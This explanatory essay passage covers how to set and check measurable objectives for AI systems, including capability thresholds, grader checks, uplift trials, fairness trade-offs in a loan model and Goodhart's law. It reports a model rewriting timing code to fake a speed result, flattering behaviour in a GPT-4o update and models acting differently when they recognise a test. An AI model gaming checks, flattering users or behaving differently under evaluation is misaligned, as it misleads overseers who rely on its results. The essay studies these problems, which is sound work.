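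| A judgement, such as helping users to reflect | Have two readers separately grade answers to hard cases | Readers may disagree about the value itself |

The second test follows from a distinction in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it.

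The new document's example of judgement is a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret, but should not treat its guess about what the user will later want as the user's decision. Readers would probably agree that secretly withholding the email is wrong, but might disagree about whether the model should have warned a user who had already rewritten it twice. If agreement between readers, measured by kappa, is 0.8 on the first question and 0.3 on the second, the team can set a threshold for withheld emails but should only report how often the model gives warnings.

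Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do in difficult cases. A model could pass every test based on such examples without anyone learning how it acts when honesty and care conflict.

The Model Spec also lacks several parts of a testable objective, including a general pass mark and a date. It describes behaviour that OpenAI is working towards, usually up to three months ahead, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document. OpenAI says the tests cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The tests help find weak areas, but a model that passes three independent tests of one rule could still break that rule in up to 63 per cent of similar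 cases (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should explain how they make models follow their specifications and report how closely the models follow them. The lender would benefit most from results for each rule, because a high overall score could hide poor results on the few rules that matter to borrowers.

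### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two for cyberattacks. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A model can reach "Critical" by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels", with early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one.

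Developers usually have to show that a model can do something, as the lender does with its loan model. In these tests, a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has to show that its model lacks an ability. One successful attack is enough to show that a model has it, but a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, and better instructions or tools might raise that rate further.

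On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened systems, and its designers had not planted a way to break in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run and did original security research in the process. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

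The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. That seems right, although the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Switching off safeguards is sensible for measuring ability, but the other two conditions make it harder to predict how the models would do against an alert company. The range also can't distinguish these models from stronger ones, since no model can do better than succeed every time. In April a model had compromised the institute's smaller and weakly defended network for the first time, so a threshold based on either test would have needed replacing within the year.

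Crossing a threshold triggers a second set of objectives, for the safeguards. For example, a developer could promise that skilled testers with 200 hours each will get no complete attack plan from the released model, and that the developer will withdraw access within an hour if they do. An objective like "add strong safeguards" is too vague to test, as is "be fair".

### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

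The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to set thresholds of this kind. Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter requires them to define tiers for each serious risk they identify. The tiers must be "measurable" and based on the model's capabilities, though they can also include other factors, such as its tendencies. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached.

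ISO/IEC 42001 requires objectives to be measurable only where practicable. The Code also allows some flexibility. A developer can use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment.

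The Code leaves the developer to choose where each tier begins. A definition such as "At least 30 per cent of trained students complete this attack with the model's help, and at most 10 per cent without it" would be measurable, even if critics thought 30 per cent too high, whereas "The model gives attackers significant help" would need more detail. The Code also requires a tier that the model has not reached, so the developer must decide in advance what would be worse than its present model.

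Developers must set out these criteria in a written framework. Another part of the framework covers who manages each risk. In an October 2026 analysis of that part, the European Commission explained that developers must also promote a healthy risk culture, which is much harder to measure than whether a risk has a named owner.

### Checking an automated grader

Because a language model's answers are open-ended, they need a grader. People can't read millions of conversations, so developers often use another language model. NIST warns that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. An automated grader can make this problem worse if its only instruction is to "rate helpfulness". OpenAI advises having models compare two answers, sort answers into categories or score them against specific criteria, because models do these tasks more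 reliably than open-ended ones.

The lender can check a grader by giving the same answers to people who can't see the grader's verdicts. Suppose they find that the grader catches 80 per cent of bad answers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of good ones. In a month of real conversations, it marks 8 per cent of answers as bad. With *g* for that share, *t* for the grader's true positive rate and *f* for its false positive rate, the true share of bad answers is

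(*g* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04

or 4 per cent. If the lender halves the number of bad answers, the grader's figure will fall only from 8 to 6.5 per cent, and even a perfect chatbot would score 5. An objective that allowed the grader to mark at most 4 per cent of answers would therefore be impossible to meet except by luck, or by changing the grader.

The check needs enough bad answers to measure the grader's true positive rate. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 40 bad ones, so the estimate would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The lender could write extra bad answers, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. It could instead have people review most of the answers that the grader marked and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

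People also make errors, so if two loan officers often disagree about whether an answer is misleading, the lender should improve its criteria before concluding that the grader is at fault. It should also repeat the check when it changes the chatbot or the grader, because a new version may make mistakes that the grader hasn't been tested on.

### Eight successes in a row

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If each attempt independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. The same calculation applies to a task with eight steps that must all succeed. To complete such a task 95 per cent of the time, the model would need to succeed at each step about 99.4 per cent of the time.

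The right metric depends on what the objective is for. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.6 per cent of the time, but will succeed in all eight only 0.4 per cent of the time. The first figure matters for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can keep trying, while the second matters to borrowers, who need the chatbot to be right every time.

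But the lender shouldn't calculate the second figure from an average. A chatbot that always gets the same 95 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong also averages 95 per cent, but it would get eight out of eight on 95 per cent of the questions, not 66 per cent. Its faults would be easier to find and fix than random ones, so testers should run each question eight times and report how many get eight correct answers.

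In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers urged NIST to consider their findings on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Unreliability is more serious in agents because one wrong step can delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads the result.

### Models that may recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently. Test cases often contain clues, such as an invented company with an odd name or a temptation that appears too conveniently. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a new NIST programme will grade models on exclusive data. This should stop developers from training on the questions, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar question as part of a test.

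Under a new hard rule in the Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even if the task looks like an evaluation. Testers could check this with pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look. Suppose that in 2 of 400 pairs the model breaks a rule only in the artificial version, and in 14 it breaks a rule only in the realistic version. If appearance made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 200.

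An even split would be less informative, because the model may have ignored the clues or recognised both versions as tests. Its written reasoning might mention that it suspected a test, but such reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. So developers also need to compare test results with the rate of violations in real use, as far as privacy rules allow, and treat a large gap as a reason to distrust the test.

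### Measuring how much AI helps people

Some thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone can't measure. The extra performance people gain from AI is called uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring uplift. NIST published the draft on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February.

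The usual design is a randomised trial. Suppose researchers randomly choose 100 of 200 students to get a model's help with a difficult laboratory task. If 60 of them succeed and 45 of the other 100 do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The standard error is about seven points, so the true uplift could plausibly be between 1 and 29. If a developer's risk tier began at 20 points, this trial could not show whether the model had reached it. Testing a model against a measurable tier can therefore require a larger study than anyone has planned.

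METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design suits a developer that wants to know whether a new model is a large step beyond the last one, but it covers a single task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

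*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) organises its advice around four kinds of validity from social science. A trial has to show that the difference it finds is larger than chance would explain, that the AI caused it, that the task measures the ability in question, and that the result applies to other people and settings. A fifth principle covers transparency and repeatability.

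Repeating a trial is especially hard when the models keep changing. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and describe shared libraries of standard tasks and testing software that tracks versions as two emerging remedies. The lender could use the same methods to test whether its chatbot helps borrowers understand their loans better than a leaflet does.

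### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a much broader kind of threshold. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past a limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

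Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. With *p*ᵢ for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* for the number of tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on progress would be a perplexity that no model may go below without approval.

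Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, needs no grader and gives one number. Testers could use text written after the model's training, which it can't have memorised. Companies would have to agree on which text to use. They would also need a common unit, because models divide words into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens usually has a lower perplexity per token even if it predicts the passage no better.

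Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

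The first and third objections are closely related. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out an attack without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without crossing it. The second objection would apply if a developer halved the probability of every real token and spread the remainder over nonsense. The perplexity in the example would double to about 5.7, although the model would still rank the real tokens in the same order.

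Perplexity is also an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predicted the next token worse than even fairly small models did, though those models could not do most human jobs. Passing human performance on this metric is therefore little help in judging when a model becomes dangerous. To decide which safeguards to require at which perplexity, the companies would still need direct tests of what models can do, such as cyber ranges and uplift trials.

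## What should be done when objectives conflict?

A company with a single limit, such as one on perplexity, only has to check whether a model is within it. The lender has objectives for error rates, security, privacy, fairness and explanations, and a change that helps with one can make another harder to meet.

Some objectives cannot be met together. If young applicants default twice as often as older ones, no realistic model can have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups, however much data the developers collect. The lender has to drop or loosen one of those objectives. Other objectives can be combined, but improving one may worsen another. Training with a strict privacy budget adds noise, so the model will probably catch fewer defaulters, but the lender can reduce this effect by collecting more loan records. NIST notes that organisations may also have to trade off interpretability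 against privacy or accuracy.

If fifty candidate models all fail, the objectives may be incompatible, or the developers may not have found a model that works. A proof can show whether the objectives are incompatible, so the lender should check its thresholds against known formulas, such as Chouldechova's identity, before anyone trains a model.

### Floors, weighted sums and rankings

Suppose the developers use validation loans to compare three versions of the loan model that meet all the other limits. Here *t* is the percentage of defaulters a version catches, and *g* is the gap in wrong flags between the age groups, in percentage points.

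| Version | *t* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2.8 |
| B | 77 | 1.8 |
| C | 74 | 0.5 |

The lender can set floors, which are levels that every version must reach (for *g*, the floor is really a ceiling):

*t* > 70 and *g* ≤ 2

Version A fails, but B and C both pass, so the lender needs another rule to choose between them. If the rule is to pick the passing version that identifies the most defaulters, the lender will choose B.

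With a weighted sum, the lender gives each version a single score:

*S* = *t* − *w* × *g*

The weight *w* is the number of percentage points of *t* that the lender would give up to narrow the gap by one point. If *w* is 1, A scores highest at 77.2, followed by B at 75.2 and C at 73.5.

If the lender ranks its objectives, it satisfies one before it considers the next. When fairness comes first, it looks for the smallest *g* and compares *t* only between versions that tie, which leads it to choose C.

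The three methods therefore lead to three different models from the same scores, and each has its own fault. Under floors, a gap of 2.1 points is unacceptable but a gap of 2.0 counts as no worse than zero. Floors can also rule out every model, as they would here if the lender required *t* above 75 and *g* of at most 1.

A weighted sum lets a gain in one objective make up for any loss in another. With *w* = 1, a version that caught 90 per cent of defaulters with a ten-point gap would score 80, higher than all three. A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise. A scores highest if *w* is below about 2.6 and C if it is higher, but no weight puts B first, because using A for a random half of applications and C for the rest would catch 77 per cent of defaulters, like B, with a slightly smaller gap of 1.65 points. A lender that wants to run one model may still prefer B.

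Ranking the objectives has the opposite fault, because the smallest advantage in the leading objective outweighs everything else. C would beat a version that caught 95 per cent of defaulters but had a gap of 0.6 points. C's advantage in that comparison may be due to chance, which moves each measured gap by about one point in a test with 1,000 good young borrowers. The lender can treat versions as tied on fairness if their gaps are within 1.5 points of the smallest. B and C then tie, and B wins because it catches more defaulters.

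Floors suit legal requirements and grave harms, where gains on other objectives should not justify an exception. They also fit NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. A weighted sum is a reasonable way to choose among the versions that pass, if the lender publishes the weights and checks whether a modest change in them would alter the result. The lender should choose its method before it sees the scores, because otherwise someone who prefers A can argue for a weighted sum on the grounds that it favors A.

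### Candidates that no other candidate beats

One version beats another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the developers add version D, with a *t* of 75 and a *g* of 2.0. B beats D on both objectives, so the lender can discard D without deciding how much fairness matters. A, B and C remain because no other version beats them. Economists call such a set the Pareto frontier, and switching from one version in it to another always worsens at least one objective.

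The frontier depends on which objectives the lender includes. If the lender adds explainability to the comparison, and D is a one-page scoring sheet that loan officers can follow, D may join the frontier. A team can make a version look pointless by leaving out the objective that version does best on.

### Private training and small groups

The harm from meeting one objective may fall mostly on one group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that training neural networks privately with DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap.

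DP-SGD protects privacy by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding noise. The limit most affects records from small or unusual groups, which often need a large influence because the model fits them badly. The noise can then obscure the little that a few records have in common.

Later work found that the effect is common but not universal. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for the well-represented classes and by 68 for the underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. Group size explains only part of the effect, and the complexity of each group's data and the type of model may also matter.

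*SoK* (2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, cites evidence that the uneven loss can occur even when the data is only slightly unbalanced and the privacy guarantee is loose. Researchers also found it in models that read X-rays and in models that predict deaths in hospital. PATE, which trains a final model on the noisy votes of models trained on separate parts of the data, caused less disparity than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy.

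The lender can measure this effect with the privacy cost gap, which *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) defines as the difference between what two groups lose when developers add privacy. Suppose the true positive rate falls from 78 to 76 per cent for older borrowers and from 75 to 65 per cent for borrowers under 30. The losses are 2 and 10 points, so the gap is 8 points. If borrowers under 30 are a tenth of all defaulters, the overall rate falls by only 2.8 points, and a lender that checked only that rate would miss most of the loss for the younger group.

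### Sensitive data for bias tests

Privacy can also conflict with measuring fairness. Testing for gaps between ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, which European law restricts as one of its "special categories" of personal data, along with religion and health.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates to 27 July, moved the exception for bias testing into a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union set six conditions:

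- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
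- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The amendments extend the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but they don't require this wider group to test for bias. The legislators also wanted to let providers use the exception while preparing for the high-risk requirements, so the lender doesn't have to wait until December 2027. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January for the practice to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" condition.

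Two of these conditions make outside audits and repeat testing harder. An outside auditor would seem to count as another party, so the lender may have to run the auditor's test and hand over only the totals. If the lender deletes the ethnicity data after correcting a bias, it will have to collect the data again to test the next version.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a prediction problem almost always has many equally accurate models, so a fairer model need not be less accurate, as people often assume. The first loan model wrongly flagged 900 good borrowers. An equally accurate model could wrongly flag a different 900, with fewer young people among them. There is less room for improvement when a model makes very few errors, because there are few to redistribute.

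The main real-world example is Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to decide on loans. It let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. Because Upstart's performance metric had a margin of uncertainty, the monitor treated any model within that margin as serving the company's purpose equally well. Several models within the margin had smaller disparities.

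Upstart objected that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models", and the two sides never agreed on how to compare the models. The search for an alternative took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one.

The case shows that a fairly narrow search can find fairer models. It is weaker evidence that those models perform as well, because a less precise measurement makes more models count as equal. If the lender tested version B on 400 defaulters, the 95 per cent interval for its true positive rate would run from about 73 to 81 per cent. Version C, at 74 per cent, would count as equally good, although the best estimate is that it misses 30 more of every 1,000 defaulters than B does. The lender should decide how large a drop in performance its business can accept, then test enough loans to detect a drop of that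 size.

Reducing disparities doesn't always require sacrificing accuracy. Black and colleagues point out that better data can reduce both errors and disparities. They also cite work on US tax audits in which researchers reduced disparities without collecting new data, by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

This possibility matters in US discrimination law, where a plaintiff can defeat a company's business justification by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) strictly defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair as the original model, and better in at least one of these respects. A model on the frontier has no such alternative.

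The paper's statistical test assumes that no alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough. A lender with few records could therefore pass because the test had little chance of detecting an alternative.

Courts and regulators have often been less strict about accuracy. Some have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others have required only comparable effectiveness. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the consumer finance regulator proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) argues that no purely quantitative definition is enough and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. It also finds that the mathematical and computational limits on searching for less discriminatory algorithms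 are weak, so companies can't easily claim that a search is impossible.

Black and colleagues want the law to make companies search for alternatives before they release a model, since a refused applicant has neither the data nor the means to build them. The US housing department, by contrast, left the burden of proof with the person who complains in its 2013 rule, because otherwise a company would have to prove that no better alternative exists. A duty to make a reasonable search largely avoids that objection, since a company only has to document what it tried.

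The search for a less discriminatory alternative has lost much of its legal force in US lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the federal law on credit discrimination does not allow claims based on effects alone. It replaces the "effects test", which included that search, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on 21 July, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this law, though in 2015 it allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

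The October lawsuit that Rouzer describes is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. States can also adopt their own rules, as New Jersey has done on disparate impact. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' argument that the state's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices. Black and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that a developer who compares two models' effects on each group has not treated any applicant differently because of race.

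### Who should choose?

One view is that these trade-offs are policy choices, which a company should not make without the consent of people outside it. The choice between A and C determines how many good young borrowers lose a loan so that the lender can avoid some defaults, and a developer's training does not qualify them to make that choice. NIST comes close to this view, holding that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but that resolving it depends on values and has to be transparent and justifiable. It also wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to use a system, which is weaker than requiring their consent.

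The opposing view is that developers know the options best. An outsider who saw only A and C might argue for months about which was fairer, while a developer could build B in a week. Black and colleagues similarly call developers best placed to search for alternatives, because building a model already means trying many.

These arguments concern different parts of the decision. Developers should find the unbeaten candidates, and people who answer to those affected should choose among them. For the lender, legislators or regulators could set the floors, and a board committee could hear from borrowers and then choose among the versions that pass. Developers would still influence the choice, because they decide which versions to build and show. Consent is also difficult, because most applicants are over 30 and a simple vote among them could favour whichever version was cheapest for older borrowers.

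### What to record

A record lets someone who took no part in the decision check it. The table gives invented entries for the loan model.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| The conflict | Versions that catch more defaulters have a wider age gap in wrong flags, and no proof shows that this is unavoidable |
| The candidates | Scores for A, B, C and D on the same loans, with margins of error |
| The method | The floors, then the most defaulters caught, as the board agreed before it saw any scores |
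| The choice and its cost | B misses 30 more of every 1,000 defaulters than A, and its age gap is 1.3 points wider than C's |
| The search | The developers stopped after 60 versions because the last 20 added nothing to the frontier |
| The people | The risk committee chose B, a panel of borrowers preferred C, and the committee answered the panel in writing |
| Sensitive data | Why the bias test needed ethnicity data, who had access and when staff will delete them |
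| Reopening | The committee will choose again if the gap in use exceeds two points, and by March 2028 in any case |

The entry on the search matters because, without it, a company can stop as soon as it finds a version it likes. Black and colleagues would require companies to document when they stopped searching and why they thought that was enough. They also want companies to test any reduction in disparity on new data, since the best of 60 versions may have a small gap by chance.

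An honest record can hurt the company that keeps it. If the lender rejects C and a young applicant later sues, the file may prove that the lender knew of a fairer model. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developers not to look for one. Black and colleagues would counter this by presuming that a company has failed in its duty if it can't show how it searched. The lender would then be worse off with no record of a search than with a record that it had rejected a fairer model.

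## Do measurable objectives improve AI systems or only their scores?

A lender that publishes the figures behind its choice of model gives its staff a reason to care about those figures. If it also pays developers a bonus for keeping the gap between age groups' rates of wrong flags below two percentage points, they could earn it by finding better information about young applicants, as the lender wants, or by dropping young applicants with incomplete files from the test.

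### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a metric becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down when governments relied on them for control. An AI metric can also become less informative in this way, even if no one cheats.

Developers can over-optimise a measure without intending to game it. Suppose borrowers rate versions of the lender's chatbot, and each version's rating is the sum of its accuracy and how reassuring it sounds. Suppose also that these two qualities are independent and vary equally between versions. If the lender keeps the best-rated of 20 versions, on average only half of that version's lead will come from accuracy. Training on the ratings can be worse than choosing among finished versions, because a reassuring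 tone may be easier to learn than the details of loan contracts.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with users, but it flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and the company later explained that these ratings had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

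Gaming means raising the score in a way that people know, or should know, does not improve the product. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a score that put one of them second on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. That score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. The highest of so many scores reflects luck as well as quality.

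Meta denied training on test questions, and its announcement called the ranked version experimental. But a customer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one that was ranked.

A model can also game a test without help from its developer. In a 2025 METR test, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but rewrote the timing code so the result always looked fast.

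### New York City's hiring law

Some laws and settlements require companies to report a metric, so it is possible to check what happened next. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced these requirements since July 2023.

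The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for all candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 still complies.

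The ratio can make hiring look much more equal than it is. Suppose another 400 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 40 of them. The audit leaves out all 400. If they were all women, the tool selected 290 of 1,400 women, and the true ratio is 0.69.

A test based on the median can also miss a larger gap among the top candidates. If 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82, just over the four-fifths that many employers treat as a pass. But an employer with hundreds of applicants may interview only the top 5 per cent. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the ratio among those candidates is about 0.6.

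For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may be exempt, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

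In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's enforcement agency had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little to look for violations itself and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

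The law has mainly changed what a small number of companies report, and this evidence doesn't show whether it made hiring fairer. Employers whose tools have poor ratios have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, so the published ratios are probably better than average. Even a full set of ratios would have to be compared with ratios from before 2023, or from similar employers elsewhere, to show the law's effect.

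### The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements

A settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department went further by setting thresholds. In June 2022 the department accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act, alleging in part that the algorithms that chose which Facebook users saw a housing ad relied on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied liability but settled the same month. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, stopped using one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

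"Variance" here is not the usual statistical quantity. It compares the people who saw an ad with the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting. With *e* for a group's share of the eligible audience and *d* for its share of the ad's impressions (each time the ad appears on someone's screen):

variance = ½ × (|*e*₁ − *d*₁| + |*e*₂ − *d*₂| + …)

People who see more ads count for more in each group's share of the eligible audience. Suppose four racial groups make up 60, 15, 15 and 10 per cent of the eligible audience and receive 70, 8, 14 and 8 per cent of the impressions. The differences are 10, 7, 1 and 2 points. The variance is half their sum, 10 per cent, which is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match.

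The Variance Reduction System reduces this figure by changing bids. Meta auctions each ad space among the advertisers who want it. The system measures who has seen a housing ad so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for the next viewer to bring the ad's actual audience closer to the eligible audience. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, says that Meta also adds differential privacy to protect individuals in the data.

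In January 2023 the two sides agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10 per cent and how many within 5 per cent. The table shows these targets for ads with at least 300 impressions, along with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Share of ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
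|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% variance | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% variance | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% variance | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% variance | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. It had passed more narrowly in an earlier period, when Guidehouse found 81.3 per cent of ads within the 10 per cent limit for race, against the same target of 80.1 per cent.

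Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also built an artificial dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads to test the sampling and the estimates of race. When it treated every ad with doubtful data as a failure, the 83.8 per cent in the table fell only to 83.0 per cent. These careful checks are good evidence that Meta calculated its results correctly. But Guidehouse had no records of individual impressions from Meta's real ads, so it could do little to check the totals.

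When the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* shows no early termination or extension on the court's docket as of November 2025. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024. The oversight thus ran out on a fixed date, and the agreement did not make renewal depend on whether the ads had become fairer.

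### What happened to the people who saw the ads

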